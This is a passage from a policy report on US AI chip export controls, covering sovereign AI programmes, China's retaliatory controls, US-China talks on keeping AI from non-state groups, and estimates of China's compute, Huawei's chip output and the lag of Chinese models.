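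Malaysia stood to lose most. Analysts expected its data centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, which would have made it the third-largest host in the world. Its national cap of about 50,000 H100s equalled only about 13,200 of Nvidia's next-generation chips. A few countries, mainly in the Middle East and Central Asia, would have gained because they had needed a licence for every chip and would have been able to buy small quantities without one.

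CSIS expected the middle-tier countries neither to submit nor to side with China. Some might work together to build a modest set of AI technologies, good enough to give them some independence. They might also rely more on open-weight models, in which Chinese developers lead. BIS withdrew the rule before this prediction could be tested.

The cut-off of Anthropic's models in June 2026 applied to allies and rivals alike, at least at first. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Customers usually had no contractual claim, because the supplier was obeying the law. For Woodward and Rogoyski, the episode showed that defenders in countries without a frontier developer can lose the best models within days, while attackers keep using open-weight models that are nearly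 as good.

### Sovereign AI and the example of Galileo

Many governments have responded with programmes for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a state can build, or at least run, under its own control. The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion, partly for four or five sites with about 100,000 AI chips each. Saudi Arabia plans 2,200 megawatts of data centres, and India supports models trained on its own languages.

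Few of these programmes greatly reduce dependence on the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security in which about 70 per cent of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, usually American. A government that moves its work from a US cloud company to a national data centre full of Nvidia chips still depends on a US export licence for its next delivery of chips.

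Training a frontier model is out of reach for nearly every state. The cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and a cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars. Europe's planned sites would each have less than a fifth of the chips in Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's US data centre. Because the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling, a determined state can build a model roughly as capable as last year's frontier models, but its adversaries may be using more advanced ones by then.

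Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it would cost a state tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to set up its own data centres to run open-weight or licensed models for government and vital services. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million more. Most states can therefore control where their models run, on what data and under whose law, and keep a fallback that no foreign official can switch off. Much everyday cyber defence, such as sorting alerts and checking code, does not need a frontier model.

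But the fallback depends on what other countries publish. US officials have considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and Quartz reports that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting foreign access to their own best models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of the weights they lawfully obtain, along with the hardware to run them.

Satellite navigation is a precedent for allies duplicating a system they can already use. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. European governments had been US allies for decades, but US assurances could not fully remove the risk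 of losing the signal.

The comparison with Galileo helps explain why states want their own frontier models, but it understates what they would need to stay independent. Galileo gave Europe lasting independence for a sum it could afford, because a navigation system does the same job year after year and its owner mainly has to replace old satellites. A single frontier model would give Europe perhaps a year of independence, and training the next one would require a larger cluster.

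Allies might do better together than alone. Belfield describes a joint project without the United States that would combine Dutch machines, East Asian factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia, giving it the chip supply that other national programmes lack. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for protection against China, so Belfield considers the project a distant second choice for them. The project may be most useful as a threat that persuades the United States to give allies a share in US projects.

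### China's counter-controls

China has the most reason to build its own supply and the most power to punish others for restricting its access. Its strongest means of retaliation is to restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, electronics and weapons, because it refines most of them. On 9 October 2025, days after BIS extended the Entity List to firms owned by companies already on it, China announced new export controls on rare earths.

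China soon suspended the October controls and promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium and other materials, as Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports. The United States delayed the ownership rule for a year and cut some tariffs. China had thus used the threat of its own export control to get a US one suspended. The supply of rare earths was still in dispute at the September 2026 summit.

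The United States can tighten chip controls only so far while its own factories depend on Chinese materials, which China could cut off in response. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's suppliers never faced this problem to the same degree, because the states they refused could rarely cut off anything the suppliers needed.

China has also copied the US legal tools. According to CSIS, it has passed at least five laws on economic security since 2020. They allow it to blacklist foreign companies, require licences for unlisted goods that might endanger its "national interests", and apply its controls abroad. US allies have fewer such powers. In 2026 China added decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to obey another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore violate Chinese rules if it stopped its maintenance work to comply with US rules.

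Beijing can also discourage Chinese companies from buying US chips, as it did when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 in 2025. This leaves Chinese developers with less computing power in the short run, but it brings customers to domestic chipmakers. It also defeats the US strategy of keeping China dependent on American chips, which works only if Chinese companies buy them.

### Talks on keeping AI from non-state groups

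Washington and Beijing compete to lead in AI, but neither wants terrorists or criminals to have AI's most dangerous abilities. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy says that neither country benefits if small groups gain biological capabilities that once required an advanced state laboratory. Xiao (2026), the center's deputy director, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. American and Chinese experts have discussed such risks unofficially since 2019, in a dialogue that produced Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*.

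An official US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 achieved little. The United States sent technical experts and China sent mainly diplomats and political officials, so the talks turned to trade. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, concluded that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and wanted above all to catch up. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) quotes this judgement, which McGuire published just before Trump and Xi took up the subject again.

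The two presidents met three times between May and November 2026:

- In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would cover best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".
- In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).
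- In Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

None of these announcements commits either country to keep particular models from anyone. Chips remained a source of friction throughout. The US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access three days before the last meeting, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected to it. The trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027.

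In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want to keep export controls out of the two countries' dialogue on AI risks. They propose that technical experts exchange methods for testing models and preventing misuse, with neither side making its precautions conditional on the other's. McGuire, who favours tighter chip controls, also wants to keep the two subjects apart, which would stop China from demanding chips in return for cooperating on safety.

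MacCarthy and Schonander also argue that the United States should not press China to restrict its open-weight models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. This is probably sound diplomacy, but it does not address the easiest way for a non-state group to obtain a capable model. Better testing does little good if a Chinese developer publishes the weights anyway.

A formal bargain may not be necessary. The superpowers had to discipline their allies to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and each needed to know that the other would do the same. To keep a dangerous model from criminals, each government mainly has to restrain its own developers. It has reasons to do so whatever the other decides, because criminals can use a published model against the country it came from. China's proposal in October 2026 to control AI technology for generating malware is a step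 of this kind. But a Chinese developer that withholds its best weights loses foreign users to competitors that still publish, so each government will want some evidence that the other is restraining its own companies.

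## What the controls have done to China's access to frontier AI

China has been subject to the US controls since October 2022, so it is the best test of whether they work. People who argue about the result often use different measures: the American chips China has obtained, its total compute, the chips it makes itself, and the quality of its models. These measures can diverge, since a company that cannot buy American chips may rent them abroad, and a country with little compute may still train good models.

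### American chips ordered and delivered

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, tries to count every AI chip that Chinese companies can use. Its figures for legal purchases are the most reliable, because chip designers publish accounts. ChinaTalk estimates from Epoch AI's data that Chinese customers bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s before October 2022 and about 237,000 A800s and H800s over the following year. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government stopped those sales in April 2025.

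Legal purchases total about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000. A third of this computing power came from the two China-only designs, the A800 and H800.

In 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) puts the limit at 100,000 chips per company. Beijing let in very few. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*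 notes that the company gave no reason.

Nvidia's accounts do not fit the 600,000 figure well. In the quarter to July, H200 sales to China made up less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue. In the quarter to 25 October, all licensed Hopper sales to China came to $2.4 billion, bringing the six-month total to less than $3.3 billion. At $20,000 per chip, half the price Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's newer B300, that would cover about 165,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or CNA's two unnamed sources overstated the number.

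Chinese companies have tried to buy weaker chips in bulk. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards, worth over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5 to 10 per cent of their orders.

### Total compute

ChinaTalk adds up four sources of compute:

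| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Rented chips are the largest item and the least certain. To estimate them, the newsletter guessed a plausible size for each known overseas project, allowed for undiscovered ones, and ran a simulation. It doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel to and from China. That seems wrong, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and Moonshot reportedly prefers to train abroad.

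A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much compute China's AI companies need, and also reached 2.8 million. The two writers did not compare figures until they had finished. But the second writer describes much of the method as "vibes-based guessing", so the match may be luck.

A reader of the first article pointed to a better check, a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) If the official meant 16-bit operations, this equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's first three rows, which cover chips inside China, add up to 1.8 million.

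Using customs records and production data, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 was in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72 per cent was in the United States. ChinaTalk's figure for China is higher, about an eighth of the world total or slightly more, mainly because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

China's compute is also less concentrated than America's. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, more than ChinaTalk's highest estimate for all of China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate the capacity of Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of that of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. A training run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would take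 almost two years at Horinger and about 50 days at Colossus 2 if both sites used their chips equally well.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and the Shanghai company SMIC makes most of Huawei's new processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based this estimate on the supply of memory, which is scarcer than the processors. Most leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly.

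| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

These chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By this measure, Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

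The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a plan for up to 1.6 million in 2026, but that figure counts dies rather than chips. The 910C and the 950 each contain two processor dies, so the plan amounts to up to about 800,000 chips. If Huawei kept to it, Epoch AI's estimate is almost double the actual number.

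Only one in six of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on HBM began in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding quickly, but if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it would make only about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

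Manufacturing equipment limits the quality of each chip. Without ASML's most advanced machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC fits with the process for Nvidia's next chips. A smaller share of SMIC's dies work, and Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer to finished product, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. But SMIC's capacity is no longer the tightest limit on production. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon be able to make millions of Ascend dies a month.

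Epoch AI expects the constraint on Huawei to shift from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) toward computing power per gigabyte of memory as China makes more HBM. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, but would have only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte would grow from about 3 times to 9 times. Under optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

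These comparisons all use data-sheet speeds, and Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice because its software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei is stronger at connecting chips, and plans systems of up to 8,192 chips this year. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips can already support large training runs, though probably at a higher cost.

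Other Chinese chip designers add less, about 200,000 H100-equivalents in total so far, according to ChinaTalk's figures. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware points out that it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and needs the same scarce memory.

### How far Chinese models trail

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's index of general ability. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI found a similar lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, using the US government's tests.

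Gaps sound much smaller when expressed as percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's annual AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best US and Chinese models. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap on the LiveBench benchmark fell from 15 per cent early in 2026 to 3 per cent in the autumn. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, thinks this narrowing could weaken the impact of the chip restrictions.

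The percentage gap between two models depends heavily on how hard the test is. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, so both got most of the available points. On Artificial Analysis' index, where top scores are further from the maximum, the best Chinese model had 47 points in late November and the best American one had 65, a gap of 28 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports these scores and notes that a recent change to the index's methods had put Chinese models slightly further behind.

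The date of the comparison also matters, because the gap looks narrow just after a big Chinese release. Kimi K3 ranked third on that index just after its release in July 2026. By mid-September it was ninth because four American companies had released better models, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports. An average over several years is more reliable, and Epoch AI's average does not support the common impression that China has caught up.

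### What H200 sales would add

An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so each one counts as one H100-equivalent. The 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong can therefore be set directly against ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute:

600,000 ÷ 2,800,000 ≈ 21 per cent

The ends of ChinaTalk's range give 13 to 33 per cent instead. The chips equal about two-thirds of everything Huawei will make in 2026. If one company had them all in one data centre, they would be nearly enough to finish a leading training run in three months.

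Other quantities from the debate give very different answers:

| H200s | Number | Share of 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ten companies with 10,000 each | 100,000 | 4 per cent |
| Reported upper limit on Beijing's approvals | 200,000 | 7 per cent |
| Reported stock in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 21 per cent |
| Ten companies with the full US allowance | 1,000,000 | 36 per cent |
| Council on Foreign Relations scenario | 3,000,000 | 107 per cent |

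The last row comes from an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, which argued that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this, since they imply that Huawei will make slightly less than 3 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 2027 and 2028 combined. But the scenario became unrealistic once BIS limited a seller's shipments to China to half of its US shipments. Nvidia would have had to ship 6 million chips to US customers first, and it will sell only about 5.9 million worldwide this year.

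The calculation understates the H200, whose extra memory makes it better than the H100 at running models. The amount that actually entered China was probably closer to the first row than to the third. Beijing's refusal therefore limited the effect of the sales in 2026 more than the terms of the US licences did.

### Why a narrow gap does not settle the question

A lag of seven or eight months could mean that the controls failed, that they came too late, that chips leaked through, or that better methods made up for missing chips. Judging the controls would require knowing how good Chinese models would be without them, which nobody can observe.

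The gap is smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. According to Epoch AI, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Under the formula for the delay from a chip shortage, a developer with a seventh of the compute would trail by 1.8 years if compute needs fall threefold a year, and by ten months if they fall tenfold. So either methods are improving very fast or Chinese developers have other help, such as distillation. This comparison is rough. American chips also serve customers around the world, and several developers share them, so a leading US training run may not be seven times as large as a Chinese one.

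Strong evidence indicates that the controls have limited Chinese developers' access to compute. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. A manager at the cloud company SuperCloud said in December 2025 that "the training of leading Chinese AI models still relies on Nvidia cards", according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the shortage makes Chinese developers less attractive to researchers because researchers there have less freedom to try new ideas.

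Companies have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, since it excuses slow progress and may persuade Beijing to admit more chips. Prices are harder to fake. By October 2026 an unofficial seller in China was asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, triple the price a year earlier. The increase is partly due to the worldwide chip shortage and Beijing's own import limits.

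Blackwell chips are a clearer case, because US law forbids their sale to China. Sellers wanted more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server. If it holds eight chips, that is about $375,000 each, or nine times the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a B300. A server has other expensive parts, and the price comes from one unnamed source. Even so, such a large premium would be hard to explain if the controls were easy to avoid.

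The controls came late and had loopholes. Chinese firms bought A800s and H800s and stockpiled foreign memory before BIS closed those loopholes, and ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up 52 per cent of China's compute. If these routes explain why the gap is narrow, it should widen as old chips become obsolete and as BIS closes the rental route.

Models released later in 2027 will be the first to show the effect of the rule on remote access, because data centres have until February 2027 to get licences for existing Chinese customers. But American developers have also strengthened their defences against distillation, so either change could widen the gap between American and Chinese models. Comparing Moonshot, which relies heavily on rented foreign chips, with DeepSeek, which is moving to Huawei's, would help separate the two effects. If only Moonshot falls behind, the remote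 access rule is probably the main cause, whereas if both fall behind equally, the defences against distillation are the more likely explanation.

Reliable figures for the compute used to develop each Chinese model would test the remaining explanation, efficiency. If a Chinese model matched an American one from seven months earlier with a tenth of the compute, that would show that better methods or answers copied from other models had replaced chips. If it used as much compute as the American model, its developer must have got access to enough chips despite the controls.

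Some of the gap would exist without controls. Qian estimates that pay at Chinese labs is roughly an eighth of the American level, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. American companies also have far more money to spend on chips.

### Whether the controls speed up substitution

Nvidia has long argued that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese competitors. Jensen Huang said the restrictions had reduced Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. A company spokesperson told Reuters that Chinese makers of workstation chips had seen "unprecedented growth since 2022".

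China is replacing foreign chips with its own. Huawei's output nearly doubled in a year, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips account for about half of the computing power inside China. It is less clear whether the US controls caused this shift. Supporters of the controls argue that replacing foreign chips was already state policy. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, made chips a priority seven years before the controls began.

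Beijing has also turned away chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. In September 2025 it told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for China, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. In 2026 it held back the H200s. These decisions show that relaxing the controls now does not restore Nvidia's market. They are weaker evidence of what Beijing would have done without the controls, because by then it had learned from three years of restrictions not to depend on American suppliers.

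The Institute for Progress adds that Huawei and its Chinese rivals cannot meet demand at home or abroad, because controls on manufacturing equipment limit their production. The figures support this, since Huawei's entire output in 2026 equals less than a million H100s and Chinese customers are still trying to buy millions of Nvidia's weaker cards. Chip controls send customers to Huawei, but it cannot supply them all because of the controls on equipment and memory. Nvidia's argument would become much stronger if the equipment controls failed or Chinese firms learned to build comparable machines.

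Software may matter more than production in the long run. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because Chinese software is unstable and poorly documented. But developers who can't get Western chips have to make Huawei's software work, and their improvements help later customers. DeepSeek is already converting its programs. Even if Huawei makes few chips for years, this work would make it easier for Chinese companies to leave Nvidia for good.

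### Lost sales and wide adoption

The controls have so far cost Nvidia little revenue, because it can sell nearly every advanced chip it makes to buyers outside China. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, even though licensed Hopper sales to China made up only about 2 per cent of the total.

Forecasts of losses vary for the same reason. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the remote-access rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, or 10 to 14 per cent of the current annual rate. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because Nvidia had a backlog of orders. Kress is probably right while chips remain scarce, but losing the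 market would reduce Nvidia's revenue once it could make more chips than its other customers wanted.

Chatham House argues instead that wide adoption of AI matters more than having the best chip. By revenue, China is far behind in adoption too. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But revenue is a poor measure of adoption, because many people run Chinese open-weight models without paying the developer, and a price war keeps prices low in China.

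Adoption also requires chips, and Chinese companies want the 3 million RTX cards mainly for running models. But Huawei is much more competitive at running models than at training them. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A foreign company that only wanted to run an open-weight model might reasonably choose Huawei. For now, few will be able to, because Huawei cannot make enough chips for its customers in China.
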